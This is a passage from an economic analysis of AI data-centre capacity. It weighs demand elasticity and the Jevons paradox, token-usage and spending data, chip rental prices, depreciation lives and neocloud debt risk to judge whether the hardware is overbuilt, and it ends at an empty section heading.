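Suppose efficiency improves by a factor e, so that the same hardware produces e times as many answers, and sellers cut the price per answer by the same factor. (The letter stands for the efficiency gain here, not the mathematical constant.) If demand has a constant elasticity ε, customers buy e^ε times as many answers. Each answer takes 1/e as much hardware, so the hardware needed changes by a factor of

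e^ε ÷ e = e^(ε−1)

A fourfold gain in efficiency has these effects:

| Elasticity | Answers bought | Hardware needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as many | half |
| 1 | 4 times as many | the same |
| 1.5 | 8 times as many | double |

When sellers pass on the full saving from an e-fold efficiency gain, customers buy e^ε times as many answers at 1/e of the old price, so their spending changes by the same factor as the amount of hardware needed. The two factors differ when sellers keep part of the saving. If sellers only halve the price after a fourfold gain, and the elasticity ε is 1.5, customers buy 2.8 times as many answers and spend 41 per cent more, but 29 per cent of the existing hardware is idle.

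Elasticity also differs between uses. Suppose half the hardware serves uses with an elasticity of 0.5 and half serves uses with an elasticity of 1.5. After a fourfold gain, the first group needs half as much hardware and the second needs twice as much, so the total rises by 25 per cent even though the average elasticity is 1. After another fourfold gain, the total is 2.1 times the original. Over long periods this favours Schmidt's position, because the uses that respond most to price come to account for most of the hardware.

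Demand can also grow for reasons unrelated to price, such as new customers or models that can do new kinds of work. If these multiply demand by g, the hardware needed is multiplied by g × e^(ε−1), where e is the factor by which efficiency improves and ε is the price elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 0.5, a doubling of demand from other causes offsets the hardware savings from a fourfold gain in efficiency.

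At the yearly rates given earlier, efficiency improves almost fourfold (1.3-fold from computing per watt and up to threefold from better models and software), while the amount of hardware, measured in watts, grows about 2.6-fold. To keep all the hardware in use, causes other than price would have to raise demand 5.2-fold a year if the elasticity is 0.5, 2.6-fold if it is 1, and 1.3-fold if it is 1.5. Falling prices alone would create enough demand only if the elasticity were about 1.7 or higher.

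### What people mean by the Jevons paradox

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that coal consumption rose sharply after James Watt's steam engine made coal use more efficient. People in the AI industry now use his name for several different claims.

The mildest version of the Jevons paradox is that people use more of a thing when it gets cheaper. Tunguz (2026) describes the paradox this way in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* and calls it the mantra of the era. But economists call this effect a rebound, and it happens at any elasticity of demand above zero. A company that needs 100 chips would need only 25 after a fourfold efficiency gain if its demand for computation stayed the same. At an elasticity of 0.5, it would need 50. The rebound would offset a third of the saving, leaving half of the original chips idle.

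Jevons himself claimed that total coal use rose, which requires a rebound larger than the saving. Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, name improved efficiency and elastic demand as the two conditions for such a rebound. In the formula, demand is elastic when the elasticity is above 1. Without other sources of growth, only a rebound this large counters the argument that capacity will sit idle.

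Writers also use the Jevons paradox to explain growth that would have happened even if prices had not fallen. Fortune (2026) reported in June that spending on language models had doubled, although the price of a token had dropped by more than 90 per cent since 2023. It cited an economist who attributed this to the paradox. If both figures cover the same years, customers bought at least 20 times as many tokens. But in those years models also became able to write working software and run as agents, and many customers would have paid 2023 prices for that.

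### Estimates from OpenRouter

To measure elasticity, researchers need price changes that demand did not cause. If a provider raises prices because its servers are full, for example, high prices coincide with heavy use.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, made the most careful attempt so far to measure how demand responds to price. They collected prices and token counts from OpenRouter, where several providers often sell the same open-weight model, and checked many of their other findings against data from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Their most credible design compares day-to-day price differences between providers of the same model. If one provider becomes cheaper than the others and its token count rises, a surge in the model's popularity can't explain the rise, because it would have helped every provider.

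They found elasticities just above 1 and concluded that the Jevons paradox is unlikely to operate across the market in the short run. The conclusion about the market depends on how much of a provider's added demand comes from rivals. If a provider that sells 100 tokens cuts its price by 10 per cent and gains 11 tokens, but takes six of them from rivals, the market gains only five. An elasticity just above 1 for one provider therefore suggests a figure below 1 for the market.

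The estimate has two large gaps. Demirer and colleagues measured how customers responded within days, so they missed any product that a company builds after a few months of low prices. They also learned little about closed models, because different providers charge nearly the same price for them and rarely change it. Weighted by use, the prices of closed models changed in 0.9 per cent of weeks, compared with 10.5 per cent for open models. But open models accounted for only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. The researchers call their estimates preliminary and say they could not fully remove the effect of demand on prices.

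*Tokens Aren't Fungible*, by whoisnnamdi, estimated the elasticity at almost exactly 1. In its regression, price explained only 18 per cent of the variation in a given model's token volume. The regression also used OpenRouter data, so it adds little independent support.

OpenRouter's post *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that when two of OpenAI's cheaper models, Terra and Luna, were discounted, their share of all OpenRouter tokens rose from 0.7 to 7.8 per cent. About three quarters of the gain came from other companies' models. A gain in share for some models always means a loss for others, even when those others sell more tokens, as most of these competitors did. One model's success after a price cut is therefore a poor guide to the whole market.

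The answer also depends on which price is used. Demirer and colleagues calculate that the lowest price for a model of GPT-4's quality fell by a factor of 1,000 in two years. Yet the average price customers paid stayed roughly level in 2025, at about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens, because they moved to better models. That year's growth in token use therefore can't have been a response to cheaper tokens, though it may well have been a response to better models. If those models took more computation per token, hardware needs grew faster than token counts.

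### Ramp's spending data

More recent evidence comes from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment. Its AI index uses transactions at more than 85,000 American businesses, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026).

Among the 1 per cent of firms that spend the most on AI per employee, spending per employee rose by nearly half in July. Citadel Securities' *Global Macro Strategy Elastic Expectations* used this rise to support the idea, based on the Jevons paradox, that cheaper AI could raise consumption enough to justify investors' revenue expectations.

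In August the same group's median spending fell by 9.7 per cent, from $7,976 to $7,205 per employee. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, the company's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, reported that the average price per million tokens had dropped from $1.15 in March to $0.68. Usage was growing, but he thought it might not be growing enough to offset the lower prices. Some firms had made cheaper models the default for their staff. Kharazian also said the fall might simply reflect the many engineers who take holidays in August, and warned that figures for such a small group are volatile. Ramp had just revised its July figure from about $7,400 to nearly $8,000.

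Growth then almost stopped. *杰文斯悖论失灵，AI降温面临重估* (2026), by the Chinese financial column 资本记事, reports that token spending rose 42 per cent in July, 1.5 per cent in August and September together, and 1.65 per cent in October. It also reports that Ramp's co-chief executive said the Jevons paradox had broken down. According to Ramp's own letter, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), the October figure is for all AI spending. Spending on tokens alone rose 2.1 per cent at OpenAI and 0.5 per cent at Anthropic. The average price of a token had fallen another 21 per cent in a month.

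By 15 November, spending on tokens was up 12 per cent on the previous period and usage was up 27.2 per cent, according to 资本记事, at an average price of $0.45 per million. These figures imply that the price fell by 12 per cent (1.12 ÷ 1.272 = 0.88). With constant elasticity the changes multiply, so the calculation uses logarithms:

ln(1.272) ÷ ln(1.272 ÷ 1.12) = 1.9

An elasticity of 1.9 would be high enough for price cuts alone to fill the data centres, but the calculation is valid only if only the price changed. If usage would have grown 12 per cent at constant prices, perhaps because a new model came out, the elasticity was exactly 1. If it would have grown 20 per cent, the elasticity was about 0.5. Without an estimate of that growth, the method gives a figure above 1 whenever spending rises and below 1 whenever it falls, whatever the reason.

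The results of the same calculation vary widely:

| Data | Usage | Spending | Implied change in price | "Elasticity" if only the price changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, long run to 15 November 2026 | 11.1 times | 4.7 times | −58% | 2.8 |
| Ramp, latest period to 15 November | +27% | +12% | −12% | 1.9 |
| OpenRouter, 5 January to 16 November | 44 times | 7.6 times | −83% | 2.2 |
| OpenRouter, latest four weeks | +39% | about 0 | −28% | 1.0 |

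The first row uses Tunguz's totals. He gives an elasticity of 4.3 for Ramp, which corresponds to a price fall of 43 per cent, but his figures for usage and spending imply a fall of 58 per cent. *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (EconoTimes, 2026), the source of the OpenRouter figures, reports that one measure of elasticity dropped from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. Buyers probably did not become that much less sensitive to price in half a year. Growth more likely slowed for other reasons, which is more worrying for data centre owners. If prices track costs, OpenRouter's customers needed no more hardware in those four weeks than in the four before, while the industry was adding about 8 per cent more hardware a month.

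Average prices can also fall without anyone cutting a price. Suppose a customer buys a million tokens of new text for $1, then switches to an agent that also rereads 9 million cached tokens at $0.10 per million. Usage rises tenfold, spending rises to $1.90 and the average price drops from $1 to $0.19. Calculating elasticity from usage and average price gives 1.4, although no list price has changed. The hardware needed grows much less than tenfold because the extra tokens are cached. Switching to a cheaper model distorts the average in a similar way.

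Both sources cover only part of the market. Ramp misses large contracts that companies sign directly with AI developers and purchases through cloud marketplaces, where Tunguz says Anthropic earns nearly half of its revenue. 中财网's *AI用量暴增支出却近乎停滞 效率悖论考验AI投资回报* (2026) notes that the OpenRouter figures leave out free models and direct subscriptions. Anthropic's own results look stronger, with Tunguz reporting that its revenue grew 13.6-fold to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. He also reports that its quarterly sales growth rose from 48 to 132 per cent when Claude Opus 4.5 lowered the cost of a task in November 2025. He infers an elasticity well above 1, but some customers may have bought more because Opus 4.5 was also a better model.

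In *Jevons Paradox in AI*, Dubach (2026) argues, by contrast, that cheaper tokens won't by themselves pay for the industry's investment. Google processes 330 times as many tokens as it did two years ago, but prices have fallen almost as fast. By the formula, cheaper tokens wouldn't by themselves fill many additional data centres either.

Customers seem to differ a great deal. 中财网 reports that large companies tend to keep the savings when prices fall, while growing companies with AI at the core of their products use more. In Ramp's data, the top 1 per cent of firms provide 80 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue. Those firms spent a median of $10,200 per employee in October, while the median firm spent $16.32. If ordinary firms began to use AI as the top ones do, demand would grow enormously whatever the price elasticity, but Kharazian sees little sign of this outside technology,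 finance and technical services. One exception is customer support, whose share of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department rose from 0.8 per cent in June to 13.3 per cent in October, though he expects support chatbots to run on cheaper, faster models.

### Optical fibre around 2000

Schmidt's rule that software always uses up the available hardware draws on the history of the PC. Telecommunications is a counterexample, if fibre counts as hardware. Alderson writes that companies spent about $2 trillion between 1995 and 2000 laying 80 to 90 million miles of optical fibre, and that only 2.7 per cent of it was in use by 2002.

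Internet traffic doubled about once a year, although telecoms executives had claimed it was doubling every three or four months, an 8- to 16-fold increase each year. Engineers also increased the number of wavelengths of light they could send down a single strand of fibre, from between 4 and 8 in 1995 to 128 in 2000. On those figures, each strand's capacity rose 16- to 32-fold in five years, while traffic rose 32-fold. With new equipment at the ends, the strands already in the ground in 1995 could have carried at least half the traffic of 2000, without the tens of millions of miles that companies added. After 2000, capacity per strand grew faster than traffic. If it had stopped growing in 2002, traffic that doubled every year would have filled the dark fibre in a little over five years.

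The figure of 2.7 per cent somewhat overstates how badly companies overbuilt fibre networks. Digging a trench costs far more than the fibre laid in it, so it makes sense for a company to lay many spare strands while the trench is open. Companies don't buy spare AI chips for this reason.

Better models and software can multiply the answers from an installed chip, much as new transmitters multiplied the traffic on an installed strand of fibre. Some forecasts of AI demand, such as Huang's millionfold increase, also resemble the telecoms executives' claims.

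Alderson thinks the comparison fails, mainly because chips are improving more slowly than they used to. He puts the yearly gain in performance per watt at 44 per cent, down from 69 per cent, and concludes that today's chips will hold their value for longer. This is the weakest part of his case, because performance per watt leaves out much of the gain in inference, where tokens per dollar more than doubled each year between the H100 and the GB300.

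He is more convincing on timing. Suppose companies build for a 50-fold increase in demand over three years and get only a 30-fold increase. If demand keeps growing at the same rate, it reaches 50-fold about five months later. That mistake could bankrupt a company with large debts, but it wouldn't leave data centres empty for a decade. The excess would last much longer if growth slowed sharply, or if better models kept reducing the hardware needed for each answer. Chips also last only a few years, so an oversupply shrinks once companies stop buying them, whereas buried fibre can stay usable for decades.

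### Flat electricity use from 2010 to 2018

Wiesner and colleagues cite a case in which demand took up the hardware but the industry hardly grew physically. Between 2010 and 2018, computation in the world's data centres rose by 550 per cent, while their electricity use rose by only about 6 per cent, to roughly 205 terawatt-hours a year, or about 1 per cent of global electricity use.

Computation per unit of electricity therefore improved about sixfold. If cheaper computing had caused all the growth in use, the elasticity would have been 1.03, just above the break-even value of 1. But video streaming, social media and cloud computing were also spreading for other reasons in those years. If use would have tripled even without a fall in price, the elasticity was only about 0.4.

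Schmidt's rule holds in this case, since software used the faster machines. But electricity use rose only 6 per cent while computation rose 6.5-fold, so investors who in 2010 expected the two to grow together would have built far too many power plants.

Wiesner and colleagues doubt that demand for computation will level off as it has before. They argue that earlier waves of demand levelled off because markets matured and human attention is limited, whereas a reasoning model can always use more computation for longer chains of reasoning, deeper searches or further training. They expect developers to use even a tenfold gain in hardware efficiency, combined with a thousandfold gain in software efficiency, to run more computation. They also point out that the largest data centres now use only about 10 per cent extra electricity for cooling and other overheads, so little more can be saved there.

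Viewers' time limits demand for video, but a company can run agents all night. Demand for agents is still limited, because customers have budgets and stop paying when a longer search no longer improves the result enough. Bai and colleagues found that extra tokens often didn't improve coding agents' accuracy, and the firms in Ramp's data that moved staff to cheaper models had apparently decided those were good enough.

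The two periods differ most clearly in how fast computing grew. From 2010 to 2018, computation per unit of electricity improved about 1.25-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's older figures for AI hardware. Computation grew 1.26-fold a year then, while AI computing capacity now grows 3.4-fold a year. That is why AI needs new sites and power plants when the earlier boom did not. If growth in AI computing slowed to the 2010s pace, owners could meet all of it by putting new chips into existing buildings, and many of the power plants and grid connections now planned for AI would not be needed.

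## When older chips stop being worth running

Nvidia's GB300 serves ten or more times as many tokens per dollar as the four-year-old H100, yet in November 2026 customers still paid about $3 an hour to rent an H100. A faster chip doesn't change what it costs to run a slower one, and the purchase price is already spent, so the owner should keep running the old chip as long as customers pay more for it than it costs to run.

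### The switch-off calculation

An H200 draws about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs 1.3 × 8 = 10.4 cents an hour. Repairs, staff and network connections add 20 cents an hour (a figure invented for this example), which brings the total to about 30 cents. An H100 costs about the same to run. The rents in the table are estimates for 28 November from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

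| Chip | Rent per hour | Fall in rent that leaves only the cost of electricity | Fall in rent that leaves only the full running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | $6.88 | 98% | 96% |
| H100 | $2.95 | 96% | 90% |

Estimates of rents vary, but not enough to matter here. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October the H100 cost $2.74 an hour in completed rentals and a median of $3.53 an hour in advertisements.

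If H100 rents fell 2.5-fold a year, roughly the rate at which tokens per dollar improved between the H100 and the GB300, they would reach 30 cents in two and a half years. At 1.4-fold a year, they would take almost seven years.

For some kinds of work, the switch-off point is much closer than the table suggests. On large models, each chip in the best GB300 set-up produced 17 times as many tokens as one in the best H100 set-up. Suppose builders install so many GB300s that competition pushes their rent down to their full cost, which Ibarra and colleagues put at $2.36 an hour. A customer serving a large model would then pay at most 14 cents ($2.36 ÷ 17) for an hour on an H100. That covers the electricity but not the other running costs, so the owner would have to find different work for the chip or turn it off. For this to happen, the rent of the closely related B300, which was $10.85 an hour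 in November, would have to fall by 78 per cent.

Even at November's rents, the same calculation puts the value of an H100 for serving large models at only 64 cents an hour, but customers paid more than four times that. Some of them probably run small models or experiments, which gain less from the newer design, and they would keep renting H100s in a glut. Others may have taken H100s because they couldn't get anything better. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that almost no GPUs were available to rent in early 2026. This second group would leave as soon as newer chips became plentiful, but nobody knows how large each group is.

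### Replacing chips where power is scarce

At a site that already uses all the power its grid connection can deliver, old chips take up power that new ones could use, which the calculation so far leaves out. Suppose a site has one megawatt. The owner can keep its H100s, which draw 1.3 kilowatts each, or replace them with B300s, which are assumed to draw about 2 kilowatts each including server and cooling. The H100s are already paid for, so only their running cost counts, while revenue from the B300s has to cover their full cost of $2.36 an hour.

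| Use of one megawatt | Chips | Rent per hour | Cost per hour | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the H100s | 769 | $2,270 | $230 | $2,040 |
| Install B300s | 500 | $5,430 | $1,180 | $4,250 |

The owner should replace the H100s with B300s, even though the H100s rent for nearly ten times what they cost to run. If it had a second megawatt, it would keep the H100s and use the extra power for the B300s.

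For H200s, the better choice between keeping and replacing them changed within a week. At the rents of 28 November, a megawatt of H200s leaves about $5,060 an hour, so the owner should keep them. A week earlier, H200 rents were 13 per cent lower and B300 rents 6 per cent higher, and replacing the H200s with B300s would have been worth about $190 an hour more than keeping them. One week's prices are not a sensible basis for rebuilding a data centre, but the example shows that the decision depends far more on rents than on whether the old chip still works.

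Retiring old chips to make room for new ones is not evidence of overbuilding. Owners do it because customers will pay for the new chips and there is nowhere else to put them. In a glut, owners would have no reason to buy replacements, so the two cases can be told apart by whether new equipment went into the space. The old chips may also stay in use, since a company with spare power elsewhere can buy them.

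In late 2024, Amazon decided to retire some servers and networking equipment early, according to its annual report, as quoted in the newsletter Behind the Balance Sheet. Amazon put the cost at about $920 million in the fourth quarter of 2024 and another $600 million in 2025. It attributed the decision to faster technological change, particularly in AI. At the time, Amazon was planning a large increase in capital spending.

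But replacing old chips also adds to supply. If the 17-fold figure holds, the 500 new chips in the example would produce about 11 times as many tokens as the 769 old ones, using the same megawatt. If many owners replace their chips at once, they can create a glut that didn't exist when they made the decision.

### Three years or six

When a company buys a chip, it doesn't record the whole price as a cost in that year. It spreads the price over the years it expects to use the chip, which accountants call depreciation. For a chip that costs $40,000 with its share of the server (an illustrative price) and has no resale value, the assumed lifetime has this effect:

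| Assumed life | Cost per year | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $13,333 | $1.52 |
| 4 years | $10,000 | $1.14 |
| 5 years | $8,000 | $0.91 |
| 6 years | $6,667 | $0.76 |

Shortening the depreciation period from six years to three doubles the yearly cost and can turn a reported profit into a loss, but the company has paid $40,000 either way. With the shorter period, the accounts show the whole cost in the first three years and none in years four to six.

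Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft lengthened the assumed life of their servers from three or four years to six in the early 2020s, according to theCUBE Research. In January 2025 Amazon cut the figure from six years to five for some of its servers and networking equipment (Hudson Labs, *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*). Meta raised its figure for most servers to 5.5 years in the same month, which lowered its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and raised its net income by $2.59 billion, or $1 a share, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. Both changes cover other kinds of equipment too, so neither is an estimate of how long AI chips alone last. In April 2026 Fortune reported that the hyperscalers still assumed server lives of roughly five or six years.

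Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, thinks a useful life of two to three years is more accurate. According to the National Law Review, he estimates that using such lifetimes could reduce the big cloud companies' reported earnings by a total of more than $176 billion over several years from 2026. Nvidia replied that its customers use four to six years because they have seen how long the chips remain useful. Nvidia has an obvious interest in that answer, but four-year-old H100s still rent for $2.95 an hour, which gives it some support. That evidence is weaker than it seems because those rents come from a period of shortage.

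The usual argument for long lives is that chips move to easier work as they age, from training the newest models to inference and internal jobs. SiliconANGLE (2025) estimated that this could extend a chip's life two- to threefold. Its analysts thought that changing the assumed life of a trillion dollars' worth of chips by one year could change operating income by tens of billions of dollars. This is right, since yearly depreciation is $167 billion over six years and $200 billion over five. Even so, theCUBE Research, which belongs to the same company, expects Nvidia's faster release cycle to shorten the standard assumed life from six years to about five.

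Much of the dispute comes from different definitions of a chip's life. The investment researcher Chris Brightman, whose argument Fortune describes, counts a chip as obsolete when its revenue no longer covers the costs of buying it, running it and financing it. For the $40,000 chip, depreciated over five years, that point comes at about $1.44 an hour: 91 cents for depreciation, 30 cents for running it and 23 cents for capital, at 10 per cent on the average outstanding value. If the chip rents for $1 an hour, it is obsolete by Brightman's definition and its owner is losing money. The owner is still better off running it, because switching it off would lose another 70 cents an hour. Brightman and Burry could therefore be right about chip lifetimes even if every chip stays in use.

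The gap between old and new chips' rents is also a poor measure of ageing, because it can widen even while the older chip's rent is rising. Tunguz found that the B200 rented for 28 cents an hour more than the H200 in November 2025 and $1.80 more in the second quarter of 2026, and called the wider gap a signal of depreciation. By 28 November 2026 the gap had reached $2.64, but the H200's rent had just risen 15 per cent in a week.

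### What owners can use again

Buildings and grid connections outlast several sets of chips. Grid connections keep their value best because new ones are hard to get. Buildings are less flexible. The 72 chips in a Rubin rack draw 166 kilowatts before cooling, while a server with eight H200s draws about 10 kilowatts including cooling. An older hall may have enough total power but still need new wiring and liquid cooling before it can take such racks.

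Long leases make this a financial problem too. Fortune (2026) reported in February that American data centre leases have usually run for 10 to 15 years. A tenant whose chips last five years therefore needs three sets to use the hall for a full 15-year lease. If it doesn't replace the first set, it pays ten years' rent on an empty hall. Fortune estimated that Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Alphabet kept $662 billion of data centre commitments off their balance sheets.

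The largest known case of older chips being put to new use is Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, built for its own models. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of it. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) lists more than 220,000 Nvidia chips there, a mixture of H100s, H200s and newer GB200s. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) estimates that they are equivalent to 276,000 H100s and use 340 megawatts before cooling, and that the chips and site together cost $12.9 billion. IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) describes the deal as a move towards selling capacity to other AI companies rather than reserving it for SpaceX's own models. Anthropic wanted the chips to meet demand for Claude and raise its customers' usage limits, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet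 AI Demand* (2026).

HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* reports, from SpaceX's stock-market filing, that Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. The fee covers both the older chips at Colossus 1 and chips at a newer site, Colossus 2, so outsiders can't tell how much of it is for the older ones. Electricity for Colossus 1 would cost about $240 million a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If only a tenth of the fee were for that site, it would still bring in $1.5 billion a year, about six times the electricity cost.

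Anthropic signed during a severe shortage, and either company can end the contract with 90 days' notice. The deal is therefore good evidence that a mixed site can find a tenant when capacity is short, but it can't show what the H100s would be worth in a glut.

### Who loses when rents fall

Until a fixed-price contract ends, the customer bears any fall in chip rents, because it keeps paying the old price while its competitors rent for less. After that, the owner bears the loss, and its lenders share it if the owner can't repay its loans. A hyperscaler can cover losses on chips with profits from advertising or ordinary cloud services. Neoclouds have little other income, and many borrow with the chips as security.

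Suppose a neocloud borrows $32,000 of a chip's $40,000 price at 10 per cent interest and repays it over four years. The loan payments come to $1.15 an hour and running costs to 30 cents, so the company needs $1.45 an hour to cover both. If the rent drops to $1, the company keeps the chip on, because the 70 cents left after running costs can go towards the loan. But it is still 45 cents short every hour, so eventually it defaults and the lender takes the chip.

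The chips stay on the market when their owner goes bankrupt. If another company buys a chip for $8,000 and expects to use it for four more years, it can break even at about 53 cents an hour before interest. Bankruptcies can therefore push rents down further, as they could in optical fibre, where the cable stayed in the ground after its first owner failed. The new owner would switch the chip off only when rents approached 30 cents an hour.

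CoreWeave is the neocloud that worries investors most. MarketPulse's *CoreWeave under pressure from mounting debt* puts the company's debt exposure at $50 billion. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Fall 25% While Credit Swaps Top 1,000 Basis Points* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 CoreWeave's shares fell 25 per cent in a week and the price of insuring its debt against default passed 1,000 basis points, or $1 million a year for every $10 million insured. BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026) calls the slide one of the deepest crises of confidence so far in the AI build-out.

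CoreWeave's management replied that customers had already signed contracts worth $104 billion, enough to cover its debt commitments. These contracts protect CoreWeave from falling rents while they last. But part of the money depends on CoreWeave delivering the service and having the capacity available, so a late data centre could hurt the company even while rents are high.

### Gartner's $3.5 trillion

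On 14 October 2026, the research firm Gartner (2026) warned that if AI companies keep spending at their current pace, investments in AI infrastructure worth over $3.5 trillion could be "exposed to impairment" by the end of 2030. An asset is impaired when it can no longer earn back the value recorded in the accounts, and its owner must then write that value down (Dina, 2026, *AI infrastructure spending*).

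Gibson (2026) reports in *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* that Gartner expects spending of nearly $1 trillion in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030. To cover the spending and its financing and earn a 12 per cent return, data centre owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030. Gartner forecasts at most $3.6 trillion, which leaves a gap of $4.9 trillion.

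The announcement doesn't show how this gap leads to the $3.5 trillion. Some of the other inputs don't fit together either. *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) reports total AI revenue of $4.4 trillion by 2030, of which at most 30 per cent counts towards the infrastructure. That would be at most $1.3 trillion, not $3.6 trillion, so the two forecasts must measure different things.

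Hong gives total spending of $7.5 trillion for 2025 to 2030, approaching $2 trillion in the last year. If spending rises steadily and owners depreciate everything over five years, a rough calculation leaves about $4 trillion on their books at the end of 2030. Gartner's $3.5 trillion would be nearly 90 per cent of that, though the share would be lower if owners depreciated buildings over their longer lives. "Exposed" therefore probably means the value that owners might have to reconsider, not the loss that Gartner expects.

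The revenue gap also looks too large because Gartner seems to require that revenue through 2030 pay for all spending through 2030, including chips installed only months before the period ends. On the same rough calculation, owners' equipment will have lost $3.5 trillion in value by then, about as much as the forecast revenue. Revenue would cover that depreciation but leave almost nothing for electricity, staff, interest or profit. That is a bad investment, but the shortfall is far smaller than $4.9 trillion, and Gartner acknowledges that the 12 per cent return could arrive at the end of 2032 at the earliest.

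Gartner expects spending on rented AI computing to grow from $66 billion in 2027 to $174 billion in 2030, too slowly for most neoclouds to recover their investment before the next generation of chips replaces the current one. It predicts that more than 80 per cent of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030. Most of their chips would presumably go to buyers who paid less for them and could charge lower rents.

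## What token counts, rental prices and idle rates show

Gartner's forecast runs to 2030. Investors and researchers look for earlier signs of overbuilding in how many tokens companies process, what chips rent for and how many machines stand idle. In late 2026 token use was still growing quickly, but rents for the newest chips had fallen from their peaks, and the first reports of unwanted servers had appeared.

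### Token counts

In May 2026 Epoch AI collected the main public token counts. Google had recently said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its products, or about 3.1 quadrillion a month. The newsletter Exponential View put the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. Both counts had grown roughly tenfold in a year. Google's had probably grown faster the year before. Dubach's figure for Google is a 330-fold rise over two years, which implies a 33-fold rise in the first year if both figures end at about the same date.

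资本记事 puts China's count at about 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026. That is 1.6 billion a second, more than Google's count and nearly a third of Exponential View's total for the world.

A token count is a poor measure of computation. Google's count very likely adds input tokens to output tokens, and it counts a token that a small model reads for a search summary the same as one that a very large model writes. Taken at face value, the counts would suggest that most AI chips are idle. The table splits the 5 billion tokens a second into input and output, assuming the count includes both. It then compares the output with Epoch AI's estimate of what the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce with Kimi K2.6.

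| Input and output tokens per request | Output within the world total, per second | Blackwell capacity, per second | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 560 million | 20 billion | 3% |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 190 million | 6 billion | 3% |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 39 million | 500 million | 8% |

Yet in early 2026 customers could hardly find a Blackwell chip to rent. Research and training explain part of the gap, because they take about half of the computing at a laboratory like OpenAI. Many customers also use larger models than Kimi K2.6; Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is significantly larger. And the capacity figures assume that every rack is fully used at all hours, but providers need spare machines for busy periods. Companies don't publish any of these quantities in enough detail to calculate the number of chips in use from a token count.

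Growth rates in token counts are more useful than the counts themselves, because an error that stays the same percentage each year cancels out. But the error changes when the mix of tokens changes. Computation grows more slowly than the token count if agents' cached input grows fastest, and faster than the count if customers move to larger models. Epoch AI doesn't know whether small or large models account for most of the tenfold growth, and notes that many providers changed their prices during the period.

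Monthly figures also depend heavily on whose customers they cover. Over roughly the same weeks in October and November 2026, token use rose 27 per cent among Ramp's customers and 39 per cent on OpenRouter, while EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports a rise of 79 per cent in paid use of large models. Spending in the EconoTimes figures grew by only 8 per cent, after 40 per cent the month before, because the average price fell by 39 per cent. Usage across the whole market can't keep growing by 79 per cent a month, since that would mean a thousandfold increase in a year.

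### How many tokens software engineers might use

Epoch AI also tried to estimate demand from the heaviest users. It started with about 30 million software engineers worldwide and a 2025 survey in which 47 per cent of developers used AI every day, which gives 14 million daily users. It then assumed that all 14 million used AI as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple.

Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. At 25 input tokens for each output token, that is about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. Some of Apple's engineers can reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which would buy about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6, including the accompanying input.

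| Assumed use by each engineer | Output tokens per day | Total for 14 million engineers, per second |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's average | 1 million | about 160 million |
| Apple's limit, spent on Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 million | about 800 million |
| Apple's limit, spent on Kimi K2.6 | 25 million | about 4 billion |

Epoch AI rounds this to a range of 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. This range counts only output, so it can't be compared directly with the world total of 5 billion. With input included, the bottom row comes to about 100 billion tokens a second, 20 times the world total. Even the top row comes to more than 4 billion, which would leave very little for everyone else. The whole range therefore describes what engineers might use one day, and is weak evidence of what they used in 2026.

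The two higher rows would also require a great deal of money. Fourteen million engineers spending $300 on each of 250 working days would cost their employers about $1 trillion a year, more than the hyperscalers expected to invest in 2026. Apple's $300 is a limit, and most engineers may spend well below it. The estimate could also be too low, because Meta's average includes employees who don't write software, the survey dates from before coding agents became common, and the calculation leaves out every other profession.

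Epoch AI concluded that a shortage, or "compute crunch", was near. Chip rental prices rose steeply over the following months, but average token prices fell.

### What a rental price measures

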